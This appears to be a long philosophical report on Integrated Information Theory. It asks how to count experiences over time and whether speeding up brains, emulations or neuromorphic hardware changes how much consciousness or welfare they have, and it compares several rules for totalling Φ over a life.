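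If that interpretation is correct, an experience can change while every unit stays in the same state, and we should count changes in the cause–effect structure. But IIT's proponents expect a system's transition probabilities to change slightly at every update, depending on what has just happened. If even the smallest of these changes alters the structure, a new experience occurs at every micro update, and the rule gives the same count as the sliding window.

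### Refusing to count

Tononi and Boly also apply their slogan "being is not happening" to felt time. A listener may feel a sequence of notes that lasted a second, but the experience itself does not flow over clock time. A sequence of brain states is something that happens, so on this view no experience consists of one.

One could conclude that IIT describes which experience exists now but does not define how many occurred in the past second. Similarly, a thrown ball has a position at every instant, but we don't count its positions per second.

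The comparison with the ball is not quite fair, because IIT assumes that systems change in discrete steps, so the micro updates in a second are finite in number and could be counted. But IIT lacks a principle of identity over time. When a complex specifies the same structure at two successive updates, the theory doesn't determine whether there is one experience that lasts or two that are exactly alike.

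Tononi and Boly don't conclude that experiences have no number. They describe the structure as "constantly renewed", which sounds more like one experience replacing another, but they don't say how often this happens.

### A system that stays the same

The rules disagree most about a system that remains in one state. Suppose a grid of logic gates stays inactive for one second, its transition probabilities do not change, and it has the same micro updates and update grain as the brain. It has 33 identical experiences if the windows do not overlap, 1,000 if the window slides, and no new experience if only changes count.

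Barrett and colleagues favour the last of these answers, that the grid has one experience when it is assembled and none after that. They are responding to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who objected that an inactive grid can have arbitrarily high Φ if it is big enough. They argue that such a grid would experience an empty, unchanging expanse, without even a feeling of time. They consider this a minimal form of consciousness, however high the grid's Φ.

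"No further experiences" could mean that the grid's experience stops soon after assembly, leaving the grid unconscious, or that it continues for as long as the grid stays inactive. Under IIT's formulas the experience can't stop, because they use only the transition probabilities and the present state. These are the same an hour later, so φ_s and Φ are the same too. Barrett and colleagues also say that the grid's mean Φ over time would be large, which makes sense only if the grid still has its Φ after the first instant. And if the experience stopped, their tiling of space and time would have a gap. The more plausible reading is that the grid has one experience, which lasts until something changes.

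Tononi's statements also imply that consciousness can continue without change. In his Scholarpedia article on IIT, he notes that a complex may specify a cause–effect structure even at a fixed point, a state in which the system remains. Tononi and Boly add that a complex can be conscious while largely inactive, as long as its units remain able to respond. A silent neuron contributes to the experience if it could fire, but not if a drug has disabled it.

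They cite as possible evidence meditators' reports of "pure presence", a vivid sense of vast space without thoughts, objects or a self. In an exploratory study, the meditators' brain activity was weaker in this state than in the others examined, especially at high frequencies. This fits the prediction about inactive systems, but it can't show how many experiences the meditators had. Their brains were quieter than usual but not frozen in one state. If an experience contains no feeling of time, nothing in it could indicate whether it is one long experience or one of a thousand short ones. A later memory wouldn't help, because both histories would leave the same memory.

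The revised definition of φ_s gives some support to counting every update as an experience. Under it, a system that is certain to stay in its present state has a φ_s of zero, so an unchanging system can be conscious only if it could have changed. If both of the copying units are on, the chance that both stay on for the next ten updates is about 0.3%. Someone who throws ten heads in a row has tossed the coin ten times, and one might similarly say that the pair has had ten experiences. But a toss is an event, and IIT identifies experiences with structures, so Tononi and Boly could accept that there were ten updates and still deny that there were ten experiences.

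### What each count does when the system speeds up

Suppose the brain with one-millisecond micro updates runs ten times faster. In a uniform speed-up, its micro updates shorten to a tenth of a millisecond. But if physics fixes the length of a micro update, they still last one millisecond, and the update grain τ has to fall from 30 to about 3. The table gives the number of experiences per second in each case, where *n* is the number of micro updates per second at which the original brain changes state.

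| Rule | Original speed | Ten times faster, shorter micro updates | Ten times faster, same micro updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per non-overlapping window | 33 | 333 | about 333 |
| One per micro update | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| One per change of state | *n* | 10*n* | no more than 1,000 |
| No count | undefined | undefined | undefined |

A uniform speed-up raises all three numerical counts in proportion to speed. The count of state changes rises this way only if the faster brain goes through the same sequence of states. A fast mind that had to wait for a slow world might change state less often than its speed would suggest. If a system never changed state, a tenfold speed-up would add no experiences by the count of state changes, but would give ten times as many by either of the other two counts.

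If physics fixes the micro update, only the count of non-overlapping windows is sure to rise in proportion to speed, provided that the best grain shortens as expected. The number of changes rises only until there is one at every micro update, and the sliding-window count doesn't rise at all. On the sliding-window count, with micro updates of a picosecond, a person would have a trillion experiences a second whether their brain ran at normal speed or a thousand times faster. Speeding up the brain would therefore reduce the number of experiences in each step of a thought. A step that takes 30 milliseconds at normal speed would span 30 billion experiences, but in the faster brain it would take 30 microseconds and span only 30 million.

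If there is no definite number of experiences in a second, the claim that the faster brain has ten times as many is neither true nor false. That brain still goes through ten times as many states per second and spends a tenth as long in each.

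## Whether fast digital hardware would have fast experiences

A program can emulate a brain by calculating what each neuron does and updating a stored record of the brain's state. If the program simulates a day of brain activity in 86 seconds, IIT doesn't support describing it as a mind running a thousand times faster than a human one. A uniform speed-up preserves Φ because it preserves the causal structure of a physical system, and the physical system here is a computer. IIT's calculation therefore applies to the computer's own logic gates. The simulated neurons could matter only as groups of those gates, and only if the groups passed IIT's tests for units.

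### A computer with 117 parts

*Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) reports this calculation for a computer small enough to analyse. The computer has 117 units and exactly simulates a target system of four logic gates, P, Q, R and S. *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2025) summarises the design and results.

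The computer resembles an ordinary stored-program machine. Its data registers hold the simulated states of P, Q, R and S, and its program registers hold the target's transition probability matrix. A multiplexer, a circuit that selects one of several inputs, uses the current simulated state to look up the next state. Buffers hold the next state until a clock lets the data registers copy it. The computer takes eight updates to simulate one step of the target, and the simulated state stays the same in between. Apart from this delay, the simulated states follow the same sequence as the target's indefinitely.

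| | Target | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 4 | 117 |
| Updates per simulated step | 1 | 8 |
| φ_s of the whole system | above zero | 0 |
| Complexes | 1, containing all four units | 24 |
| Φ | high for its size | at most 6 in each complex |

A clock alone can reduce the φ_s of a whole computer to zero. The clock drives the other parts, but if none of them affects it, cutting every connection from them to the clock changes nothing. Because one such cut is enough, the whole has no integrated information, however much its other parts interact.

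Findlay and colleagues also replaced the target with four units following Rule 110, in which each unit's next state depends on its own state and those of its two neighbours. The target's cause–effect structure changed substantially, but the computer's structures remained simple and much the same. According to *Only what exists can cause*, the computer's small complexes, which include memory registers and the clock, would be the same whatever it simulated.

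These results depend on the 2023 definition of φ_s. Under the revised definition, a target made of perfectly reliable gates would have a φ_s of zero too, so a comparison would need some randomness in the target. Marshall and colleagues propose to add this in future work.

### Why larger units don't recover the target

One could object that single gates are the wrong grain. Black-boxing can raise φ_s, and eight updates of the computer correspond to one step of the target, so the computer could instead be described as four macro units, one for each simulated gate, with an update grain τ of eight.

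Marshall and colleagues give two reasons why this fails. The computer's intrinsic units don't correspond to the functions that matter for the simulation, and its architecture has bottlenecks, central parts that many influences have to pass through.

The rules for macro units explain why a bottleneck prevents the computer from having working macro units for both P and Q. A macro unit for P would need the register that stores P's state and the parts that work out P's next state. A macro unit for Q would need its own register and many of the same parts. But the computer has one multiplexer, and a part can belong to only one macro unit. If the multiplexer goes to P, Q has only a memory cell and can't respond to P, R and S. Leaving the multiplexer in the background doesn't help, because a background unit may carry influence for at most one macro unit.

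Each macro unit must also be integrated internally. A register and a stretch of program memory cannot form a macro unit if the register never affects the memory, because influence then runs only one way.

Marshall and colleagues argue that a computer of this kind would fragment in the same way at any size, because a larger version would have the same bottlenecks. Tononi and Boly make the stronger claim that IIT can already prove that present-day computers would not have our experiences even if they did everything we do. The fragmentation argument is strongest for a machine in which one processor calculates every neuron in turn, and weaker for chips with thousands of parallel processors, which have fewer parts that everything must share. Nobody has calculated φ_s for a real chip of either kind.

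### Making the program faster

If the 117-unit computer updates eight billion times a second, the simulated system takes a billion steps a second. Doubling the hardware's speed doubles the number of simulated steps per second, but the φ_s of the whole computer is zero at both speeds. The computer lacks the four-unit complex that would have had the target's experience, so running it faster doesn't make that experience occur more often.

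A programmer can also speed up an emulation on an ordinary computer by writing more efficient code, without changing the hardware's speed. Running other programs on the same processor slows the emulation down. These changes alter how fast the simulated brain goes through its states, but they don't rewire the chip or create the missing complex.

*Only what exists can cause* discusses a very fast computer that simulates a person's neurons precisely enough to predict each choice before the person makes it. If the computer is conventional, IIT implies that it computes the choice first but has no experience of deciding. The person experiences deciding later, at the speed of the brain.

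### Hardware wired like a brain

IIT does not rule out consciousness in silicon. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and AI* distinguishes IIT both from the view that computation is enough for consciousness and from the view that only living things can be conscious. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) accepts that a silicon brain would be conscious as we are if it satisfied IIT's postulates and its causal structure closely resembled that of a natural brain.

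Neuromorphic hardware is the most obvious candidate for fast experiences. It imitates the nervous system with many physical elements that work in parallel, communicate when something happens and adapt locally. The most favourable design under IIT gives each neuron its own physical counterpart and each synapse its own connection. The hardware itself could then contain a large complex, whose speed would be a physical fact.

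Marshall and colleagues suggest testing such simulations on BrainScaleS, a European neuromorphic platform whose analogue circuits run about a thousand times faster than the neurons they imitate. If a system like this reproduced the transition probabilities of a conscious piece of cortex, with its delays and noise in proportion, it would have the same Φ in each state and a temporal grain about a thousand times shorter.

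A chip can be called neuromorphic, and imitate neurons very well, without meeting that demanding condition. Some designs save space by using one circuit to update many neurons in turn, which brings back the shared parts that broke up the 117-unit computer. Others send all their signals through a common router.

Marshall and colleagues plan to model a neuromorphic computer while it simulates a target. They leave open whether the computer would have little causal structure of its own, a rich structure unrelated to the target's, or one that resembles the target's. In the second case, the chip would have its own experiences at its own rate, and nothing about them could be inferred from the program's speed. Neuromorphic systems are harder to analyse than conventional ones because the bottlenecks that break up a conventional computer also simplify the calculation. Marshall and colleagues also want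 to study quantum computers, for which IIT's implications are equally unsettled.

### The functionalist reply

Computational functionalists hold that performing the right computation is enough for consciousness. *Computational functionalism probably can't explain phenomenal consciousness*, which argues against this view, distinguishes two versions of it. One claims that a perfect atom-level simulation of a brain would have the brain's experience. The other claims the same for a simpler simulation that runs in real time on a computer small enough to fit on Earth. A functionalist has no obvious reason to think the experience would disappear if this simpler simulation ran faster, because it would still carry out the same steps. On this view, the program's speed determines how fast the mind runs, and the clock rate matters only because it affects the program's speed.

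Findlay and colleagues' finding of a φ_s of zero shows how far IIT and functionalism disagree. It doesn't refute functionalism, because functionalists don't accept φ_s as the test of consciousness. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015), a critique of IIT's opposition to functionalism, notes that according to IIT, a conventional computer would not be conscious even if it ran a flawless simulation of a human brain. That simulation would describe its pain in the same words as the person it copied.

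Tononi and Koch (2015), in *Consciousness*, accept that consequence and conclude that such a computer would experience almost nothing. They compare it to a computer that simulates a giant star without bending spacetime around itself. Functionalists can answer that a simulated calculator does add. The dispute is over whether experience is more like gravity or addition, so neither comparison will persuade someone who is undecided.

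Matching the computer's internal states to those of the target would not be enough under IIT either. Albantakis and colleagues describe three small systems that open a tollbooth after eight valid coins. All three go through the same cycle of overall states and stay in their current state when no coin arrives, but their wiring differs, and so do their cause–effect structures.

Functionalists can argue against IIT with a thought experiment. Surgeons replace a person's neurons one by one with tiny chips that respond to signals exactly as the neurons did. Under IIT, the experience can survive this if each chip counts as one unit with the same causal role as the neuron it replaced. Engineers then move the chips' work to a central processor, one chip at a time. At some point the large complex breaks up, but the person never reports a change. IIT's proponents have to say that the person's reports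 became false without any change in the person's behaviour.

In *The unfolding argument* (2019), Adrien Doerig and colleagues raise a related objection to IIT's testability. A network with feedback can be rebuilt as a larger network without feedback that gives the same outputs for as long as an experiment lasts. IIT assigns no consciousness to the second network, but its reports match those of the first, so no experiment that relies on reports can show that IIT is right about the difference. Marshall and colleagues instead defend testing the theory in healthy adults, whose consciousness nobody doubts, and then extrapolating. They acknowledge that the extrapolation deserves only as much confidence as those tests support. Given how contested the human evidence is, IIT's conclusion about computers is better treated as a consequence of the theory than as a finding about computers.

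### The wait between ticks

A neuromorphic chip with a large complex might still run on a clock, as most digital chips do. At each tick, its registers take on new values. Signals then pass through the logic between the registers and settle, and nothing more happens until the next tick. If the signals take 0.3 nanoseconds to settle, a chip running at a billion ticks a second waits 0.7 nanoseconds at the end of each one-nanosecond cycle. Doubling the clock speed shortens the cycle to 0.5 nanoseconds and the wait to 0.2, but the signals travel no faster.

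A commenter in an online forum argues from this that raising the clock rate makes no moral difference, because it only shortens the delay between bursts of signals, and the length of that delay matters no more than the length of a period of unconsciousness.

The analogy assumes that the system has no experience while it waits. In IIT, inactivity alone doesn't end an experience, because experience depends on what the units could do. But the registers in a waiting chip can't affect one another until the next tick, so whether the chip has an experience while it waits depends on the length of the update that IIT selects.

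In a simple example, two registers, A and B, copy each other perfectly at every tick, and each clock cycle contains ten micro updates. Between ticks, each register keeps its value from one micro update to the next, so over one of these micro updates the pair has a φ_s of zero and each register alone has a φ_s of 1. Any ten consecutive micro updates include exactly one tick, so each register ends up with the other's earlier value, and the pair's φ_s is 2 under the 2023 definition.

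On this simple calculation, the pair at the longer grain has the highest φ_s throughout the cycle, so its experience continues during the wait. Doubling the clock rate would reduce τ from ten micro updates to five and leave φ_s at 2. Each state and its experience would last half as long.

The full procedure in *Intrinsic units* might give the opposite answer. When it calculates how B affects A over a long update, it replaces B's inputs with noise. B keeps its value between ticks by feeding that value back to itself. If noise replaces this input too, B loses its value before the tick arrives, unless the tick comes at the next micro update. The pair would then be integrated only immediately before each tick and would be two separate registers for the rest of the cycle. The commenter's analogy would hold for the pair, and a higher clock rate would bring its brief experiences closer together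 without shortening them.

Which of these answers follows depends on details of the macro-unit rules that are unrelated to the chip's behavior. Some neuromorphic chips avoid the problem because they have no common clock and their elements respond whenever a signal arrives. Speeding up such a chip means making its elements respond faster.

### Small complexes that update quickly

Each of the 24 complexes in Findlay and colleagues' computer has positive Φ, so under IIT each has an experience, however slight. Their Φ values sum to at most 24 × 6 = 144 ibits, but the complexes are separate, so no subject has an experience of that size. One of these complexes may contain very little. For example, a single bit that reliably holds its own value has a Φ of only 2 ibits. It has one distinction and one relation, which contribute 1 ibit each by the arithmetic used for the two copying units at the start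 of the report.

Tononi and Boly call such complexes "ontological dust" when they occur in the brain outside its main complex, and do not regard them as conscious in any meaningful sense. This is a judgement about size, since the definitions set no minimum Φ for consciousness. Tononi and Koch expect the small complexes in a digital computer to exist on the picosecond timescale on which its transistors switch. A processor could therefore contain a vast number of small complexes that update billions of times a second. Whether they account for most of a total depends on how one adds Φ over time.

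The revised definition of φ_s penalises reliability, which makes even the speed of any such experiences uncertain. Suppose a memory bit updates a billion times a second and flips by mistake once in a trillion updates. Over one update, its φ_s is only about 10⁻¹² ibits, because the bit is almost certain not to change. If nothing overwrites the bit, its φ_s peaks at 0.427 ibits when measured over about 360 billion updates, or six minutes. If the bit qualified as a unit at that six-minute grain, this component of a very fast chip would have a far longer grain than a human brain. Doubling the clock rate would halve the six minutes only if the bit also flipped by mistake twice as often per second.

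## Ways of totalling integrated information over a life

To compare a chip that contains billions of tiny complexes with a brain that contains one large complex, we need a rule for adding up Φ over time. The formulas below extend IIT using its own quantities, but they are not part of the theory.

### Four candidates

Let Φ(t) be the Φ of a subject's complex at time t, measured in seconds on a clock that travels with the subject. If the life lasts T seconds, its clock-time total is

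C = ∫₀ᵀ Φ(t) dt.

The unit is the ibit-second, and each moment counts in proportion to how long it lasts. The per-moment total ignores length. For a life of N moments it is

M = Φ₁ + Φ₂ + … + Φ_N,

in ibits. If every moment lasts d seconds, then C = d × M, so the two totals rank lives in the same order as long as all the subjects have moments of the same length.

One can also keep the mean Φ̄ = C/T and the duration T as separate numbers. A fourth option is a changes-only total K, which adds Φ for the first moment and then only for moments whose cause–effect structure differs from that of the moment just before.

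M depends on how one counts moments. Unless the text mentions a sliding window, the examples here use windows that don't overlap.

### One life at two speeds

An 80-year life lasts about 2.52 billion seconds. If every second is conscious, it contains about 84 billion moments of 30 milliseconds, the length Marshall and colleagues suggest for the human brain. With six hours of dreamless sleep a night, it contains about 63 billion. The calculation uses a Φ of 100 ibits for every moment as a placeholder, since nobody knows the Φ of a brain.

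Suppose a copy of the brain, built in hardware with the same causal structure, goes through the same states a thousand times faster, and its surroundings are sped up by the same factor. Each moment lasts 30 microseconds, and the whole life lasts about 29 days. The last column of the table adds a grid of logic gates that has the same Φ and the same 30-millisecond grain but stays inactive for 80 years.

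| | Original life | Copy, 1,000 times faster | Inactive grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 80 years | 29 days | 80 years |
| Clock-time total (ibit-seconds) | 252 billion | 252 million | 252 billion |
| Per-moment total (ibits) | 8.4 trillion | 8.4 trillion | 8.4 trillion |
| Changes-only total (ibits) | 8.4 trillion | 8.4 trillion | 100 |
| Mean Φ (ibits) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Clock-time total, per second | 100 | 100 | 100 |
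| Per-moment total, per second | 3,333 | 3.3 million | 3,333 |

(The changes-only figures for the two brains assume that the experience changes at every moment.)

The speed-up divides the clock-time total by a thousand and leaves the per-moment total unchanged. The clock-time total grows by the same amount per second in both brains, while the per-moment total grows a thousand times faster in the copy. The fast life as a whole therefore contains no more integrated information than the slow one on any of these totals. The copy would accumulate more only on the per-moment or changes-only total, and only if it lived past the 29 days.

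Counting with a sliding window can change this result. If micro updates last one millisecond in the original and shorten in proportion to the speed-up, each life has about 2.5 trillion moments, and the per-moment totals are again equal. But if physics fixes the micro update at δ seconds, every subject has 1/δ moments per second at any speed. The per-moment total M is then C/δ, which is the clock-time total C in different units, so it also falls a thousandfold.

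### Mean Φ as intensity

Barrett and colleagues propose mean Φ as a measure of the intensity of global states, such as wakeful rest or anaesthesia, and not of the amount of consciousness. They pair it with two other measures, the variance and the complexity of the cause–effect structure. The inactive grid has a large mean Φ but zero variance and minimum complexity.

Albantakis and colleagues, by contrast, equate Φ with the quantity of consciousness. Anyone who treats C or M as an amount of consciousness assumes the same. On the other view, 8.4 trillion ibits is the total of one of several aspects of experience, and Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone has properly defined which one.

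A uniform speed-up doesn't alter the mean or the variances over a whole life, because the same values occur in the same proportions. It can alter them over a fixed stretch of clock time. If Φ rises and falls over a day, it hardly varies within one second of the original life. One second of the copy's life covers nearly 17 minutes of the same history, so the variance within that second is usually larger.

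If speed changes partway through a life, the mean also depends on whether it is taken over seconds or over moments. Suppose someone has 42 billion moments over 40 years at normal speed with a Φ of 100, then another 42 billion moments a thousand times faster with a Φ of 200. The second period takes 14.6 days. The person's mean Φ is 100.1 when averaged over seconds and 150 when averaged over moments.

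Reporting duration separately from the mean prevents a one-second life from scoring as high as one of 80 years. But when one life has the higher mean and the other lasts longer, comparing them requires deciding how much extra duration makes up for a lower mean. Multiplying the time-weighted mean by the number of seconds gives the clock-time total again, and multiplying the moment-weighted mean by the number of moments gives the per-moment total, so the choice between those totals remains.

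### Adding pleasure and pain

A happy life and a miserable one could have the same value on every row of the table. Albantakis and colleagues don't count affect among the essential properties of experience, since one can conceive of an experience without any mood, so a high Φ need not be good or bad for anyone. A welfare total needs a second factor, the valence v, which is positive for pleasant experiences and negative for unpleasant ones:

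W_C = ∫ v(t) f(Φ(t)) dt, or W_M = v₁ f(Φ₁) + v₂ f(Φ₂) + … + v_N f(Φ_N).

The function f sets the weight given to each value of Φ. Suppose the original life includes one minute, or 2,000 moments, of severe pain, with v = −1. In the copy, the same 2,000 moments take 0.06 seconds. The pain contributes −60 × f(100) to the original's clock-time welfare and −0.06 × f(100) to the copy's. It contributes −2,000 × f(100) to the per-moment welfare of both.

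Valence has to be multiplied by f(Φ) at each moment before averaging over a life. For example, if f(Φ) = Φ and a life is half pleasant (v = +1, Φ = 150) and half unpleasant (v = −1, Φ = 50), the mean of the products is +50. Averaging first gives a mean valence of 0 and a mean Φ of 100, whose product is 0.

Using the product v × f(Φ) also assumes that two equally intense pains can differ in how much consciousness they involve. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda Draft 3* lists whether they can as an open question. If a higher Φ already makes a pain more intense, multiplying by f(Φ) counts the same difference twice.

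The forum post *Experience size* gives a reason to keep the factors separate. An ache in both arms is worse than an ache in one, even if no part is more intense, because the pain takes up more of what the person feels. The post therefore calculates the welfare of an experience by summing hedonic intensity over its parts, then sums or integrates that welfare over time. It doesn't use IIT, and its "size" need not match Φ, but f(Φ) could play the same role.

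Anyone who wants to use Φ as a weight still has to decide which Φ to use. If a slight itch during an engrossing film is weighted by the Φ of the whole experience, a richer film makes the itch count for more, which seems wrong. Tononi and Boly, writing for a different purpose, hold that the degree to which a content exists within an experience corresponds to the degree to which a part of the cause–effect structure, a "Φ-fold", exists. This suggests weighting the itch by the Φ of its own fold. But IIT's detailed accounts so far cover the feelings of space and time, and nobody has identified the fold of a pain.

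### When the grain switches

The per-moment total can fall sharply after a tiny physical change. Suppose a system's micro units update every millisecond, and its φ_s is 1.0 at a 1-millisecond grain and 0.99 at a 100-millisecond grain. IIT selects the grain with the higher φ_s, so the system has 1,000 moments a second. If a small drop in noise then raises φ_s at the longer grain to 1.1, IIT selects that grain instead, and the system has 10 moments a second. The sum of φ_s per second falls by about 99%, from 1,000 × 1.0 = 1,000 to 10 × 1.1 = 11, even though the system is more integrated than before.

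With a sliding window, the system still has a new moment at every micro update, so the sum rises to 1,000 × 1.1 = 1,100 instead of dropping. The clock-time version also rises, from 1.0 to 1.1 per second.

With non-overlapping windows, switching to a grain τ times longer lowers the sum whenever φ_s rises by a factor smaller than τ. The sum rises in Marshall and colleagues' eight-unit circuit, where φ_s increases about eightfold, from 0.135 to 1.118, while the update only doubles in length. With one-millisecond micro updates, the sum would go from 135 to 559 per second.

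These sums use φ_s because φ_s decides which grain wins. Totals of Φ are also a problem because two grains with nearly the same φ_s can have very different Φ. Ten micro units can specify up to 2¹⁰²³ − 1 relations, but if they form five macro units of two, the maximum is about two billion. Switching from the first grain to the second could therefore also cut the clock-time total enormously, and a sliding window wouldn't prevent this. A better way of counting moments removes one source of sudden jumps, but the other is IIT's rule that only the winning grain counts. Anyone who finds such jumps incredible has a reason to doubt that rule as well as the total.

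### Speed against size

Zaeemzadeh and Tononi (2024), in *Upper bounds for integrated information*, worked out how large IIT's quantities can get in a system of n two-state units. For two or more units, φ_s can't exceed n(n − 1), the number of connections between different units. The φ of a set of units over its cause or effect can't exceed the number of connections between the set and that cause or effect. The sum of φ over all distinctions can grow roughly as 2ⁿ, because the number of subsets grows that fast. The sum over all relations can grow roughly as 2^(2ⁿ), because almost any collection of distinctions could form a relation.

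This last kind of growth is so steep that speed can hardly compete with it. Each added unit multiplies the maximum number of relations by about 2^(2ⁿ):

| Units | Maximum number of relations | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 127 | |
| 4 | 32,767 | 258 times |
| 5 | 2.1 billion | 65,538 times |
| 6 | 9.2 × 10¹⁸ | 4.3 billion times |

If Φ grew in proportion to these maxima and f were linear, going from four units to five would outweigh a thousandfold speed-up, even on the per-moment total per second. Going from eight units to nine raises the maximum by a factor of about 10⁷⁷, whereas shortening a 30-millisecond grain to 10⁻⁴³ seconds, near the smallest times in physics, would be a speed-up of only about 3 × 10⁴¹.

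Real systems fall short of the maxima, often by a long way. If a set of units reaches the highest φ its connections allow, no smaller set inside it or larger set around it can do the same over any of the same units. In the extreme case, every unit completely determines its own next state, as in a bank of memory bits. Each bit then has its maximum φ and every larger set has none, so doubling the number of bits only doubles the sum.

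Wiring also affects the total. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi show that the sum over relations is largest when distinctions of the same size have the same φ, which regular grids can roughly achieve but randomly wired networks can't. They also constructed networks that come very close to a tighter upper bound that still grows about as fast as 2^(2ⁿ), so the steep growth isn't just the result of a loose bound. However, they chose the most favourable state of each network, and their results don't require the networks to be complexes. They expect the densely connected back of the cortex to have a "hyper-astronomical" Φ, but this is a conjecture.

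*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) compares calculated Φ values of 0.48 ibits for a simple network and 11,452 for a highly recurrent lattice. If each moment is weighted in proportion to its Φ, the simple network would have to run about 24,000 times faster than the lattice to match its per-moment total each second. Running faster would not close the gap in the clock-time total.

Adding up φ_s instead of Φ would favour speed far more. Two units can have at most 2 ibits of φ_s, so a thousandfold speed-up could give them slightly more per second than 45 units can have at normal speed. But IIT's proponents don't use φ_s to measure the amount of consciousness.

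### Choosing a weight for Φ

In the online discussion *super additivity of consciousness*, one contributor asks why a mind ten times as large should have experiences 1,024 times as intense, rather than ten times as intense or no more intense at all. The contributor would be surprised if the experiences of an animal with a smaller brain turned out to be exceptionally faint. The maximum number of relations in IIT grows far more than 1,024-fold, from 1 for one unit to about 9 × 10³⁰⁷ for ten.

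A logarithmic weight, f(Φ) = log₂(1 + Φ), slows this growth. For the same two maxima, it gives 1 and 1,023, almost exactly the figures the contributor found excessive. Without the added 1, the weight would be negative for any Φ below one ibit, and a faint pain would count as a benefit. One could also take the logarithm twice, or give every experience above some threshold the same weight and all others none.

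The next table compares these options. Each network is assumed to have the maximum number of relations, R, which stands in for Φ. The third column gives the number of units that must be added to a five-unit network to raise its total per second, summed moment by moment, as much as a thousandfold speed-up would. The fourth column gives the combined weight of two five-unit networks as a share of the weight of one ten-unit network.

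| Weight | Value for n units | Units to add | Two fives against one ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: R | 2^(2ⁿ − 1) − 1 | 1 | almost 0% |
| Logarithmic: log₂(1 + R) | 2ⁿ − 1 | 10 | 6% |
| Double logarithmic: log₂(1 + log₂(1 + R)) | n | 4,995 | 100% |
| Threshold: 1 if R is high enough | 1 | no number suffices | 200% |

The last column bears on a disagreement about patients who have had surgery to cut the bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain. *Experience size* assumes that such a patient has two streams of experience, each about half as big as the original. If so, putting the patient in an ice bath is about as bad as putting anyone else in one, or perhaps 0.99 times as bad. According to the post, Bob Fischer, who led research on the moral weight of animals at Rethink Priorities, thinks it is nearly twice as bad, say 1.98 times, because each half can still suffer almost as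 intensely as the whole did.

Among these weights, only the double logarithm gives roughly the post's answer, and only the threshold gives roughly Fischer's. With a linear weight, the operation would remove practically all of the patient's capacity for welfare, which contradicts both answers. This counts against a linear weight only if brains come near the maxima, as Zaeemzadeh and Tononi's conjecture about the cortex suggests they do.

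A logarithmic weight has its own drawback because its results depend on the unit of measurement. With Φ in ibits, the lattice with a Φ of 11,452 has about 24 times the weight of the simple network. If IIT had used natural logarithms instead of base 2, every value of Φ would be about 31% smaller, and the lattice would have about 31 times the weight. A linear weight gives the same ratio in any unit. Anyone who uses log₂(1 + Φ) therefore has to explain why one ibit is special.

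It is hard to decide where to put a threshold. An 80-year life just below it would count for nothing, while a slightly more integrated one would count in full. Barrett and colleagues suggest calling the simplest cases "proto-consciousness" and reserving "consciousness" for structures with enough complexity and the right kinds of content. They note that this might ease worries about granting moral status too widely. Their distinction would not be a threshold on Φ, though, since a large enough inactive grid would pass any such threshold.

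### When small, fast complexes dominate

The same choice matters in debates about animals. *On moral scaling laws*, another forum post, argues that if shrimp suffer even 10% as much as humans in comparable states, shrimp charities are probably the most effective animal charities by orders of magnitude. There are so many shrimp that the conclusion depends almost entirely on how much weight each one is given.

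For complexes, the condition is easy to write down. Suppose there are N small complexes, each with integrated information Φ_s and r_s moments per second, and one large complex with Φ_b and r_b. If valence is equal, the small ones dominate the per-moment total when

N × r_s × f(Φ_s) > r_b × f(Φ_b).

For the clock-time total, the two rates drop out.

Suppose a chip has ten billion memory bits, each a complex with a Φ of 2 ibits and a billion moments per second. With a linear weight, the chip's per-moment total is 2 × 10¹⁹ ibits per second. A brain with 33 moments per second would need a Φ of about 6 × 10¹⁷ ibits to match it. Six units could in principle specify more than 6 × 10¹⁷ relations. The table shows how many units the brain's complex would need under each weight if it had the maximum number of relations and that number again replaced Φ.

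| Weight | Per-moment total | Clock-time total |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 6 | 6 |
| Logarithmic | 59 | 34 |
| Double logarithmic | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 14 billion |
| Threshold above 2 ibits | enough to pass | enough to pass |

With a linear or logarithmic weight, the brain's total is much larger than the chip's if the brain is anywhere near the maximum, and the chip's enormous advantage in speed hardly matters. With a double logarithm, the chip's total is larger. If the brain's units are minicolumns, this is true even of the clock-time total, because a human cortex has far fewer than 14 billion minicolumns. In that case the number of bits is enough, regardless of their speed. A threshold excludes the bits altogether, which fits Tononi and Boly's dismissal of such complexes as "ontological dust".

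A brain whose Φ lies far below the maximum would need more units than the table shows. The chip's figures are also uncertain, because under the revised definition of φ_s a very reliable bit might have a grain of minutes, giving each bit fewer moments per second than the brain.

The bits might not feel anything pleasant or unpleasant. If v is zero for each of them, they add nothing to welfare under any weight, however fast they run. IIT doesn't explain which structures feel good or bad, so it can't establish that v is zero, but it also gives no reason to think that a single bit is in pain.

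### Whether an exact repetition adds anything

Suppose an operator resets the fast copy to the beginning of its life each time it reaches the end. In 80 years it could live the same life a thousand times. The per-moment total would be 8.4 quadrillion ibits. The changes-only total would be the same, because it compares each moment only with the one before. The clock-time total would be 252 billion ibit-seconds, the same as for the original person's single life.

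A stricter total would count each kind of experience once, however often it occurred. The thousand runs would then count as one, and even the first run would add nothing to what the original person had already experienced.

Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, asks whether two brains in exactly the same state have two experiences, which he calls Duplication, or share one, which he calls Unification. He argues against Unification, under which copying a brain in severe pain would create no further pain. He thinks it implausible that an identical brain state elsewhere could make torture any less wrong.

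He extends the point to earlier times. If a past brain could make a present one redundant, someone's brain might start producing experience at 10:32 this evening, when it entered a state no brain had been in before, and stop two minutes later, when it entered a sequence of states some brain had already gone through. Nobody could then tell whether pricking a finger would cause pain.

The universe may also be infinite, in which case every possible human brain state almost certainly occurs somewhere. Under Unification, which counts identical experiences only once, nothing anyone did could then add or prevent a single experience. Observations would also lose their value as evidence. Astronomers measure the cosmic background radiation at 2.7 kelvin, but in an infinite universe a small fraction of observers get 3.1 by mistake. We trust the first figure because far more observers see it. Under Unification,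 the two readings would be equally common.

Arnold Zuboff, who holds that there is just one person in all conscious life, was the only explicit defender of Unification that Bostrom found. Zuboff imagines swapping two identical brains piece by piece until each lies where the other was. Since no single step moves you across, he concludes that you were on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that the case raises a puzzle about who is who, but that there are two experiences throughout.

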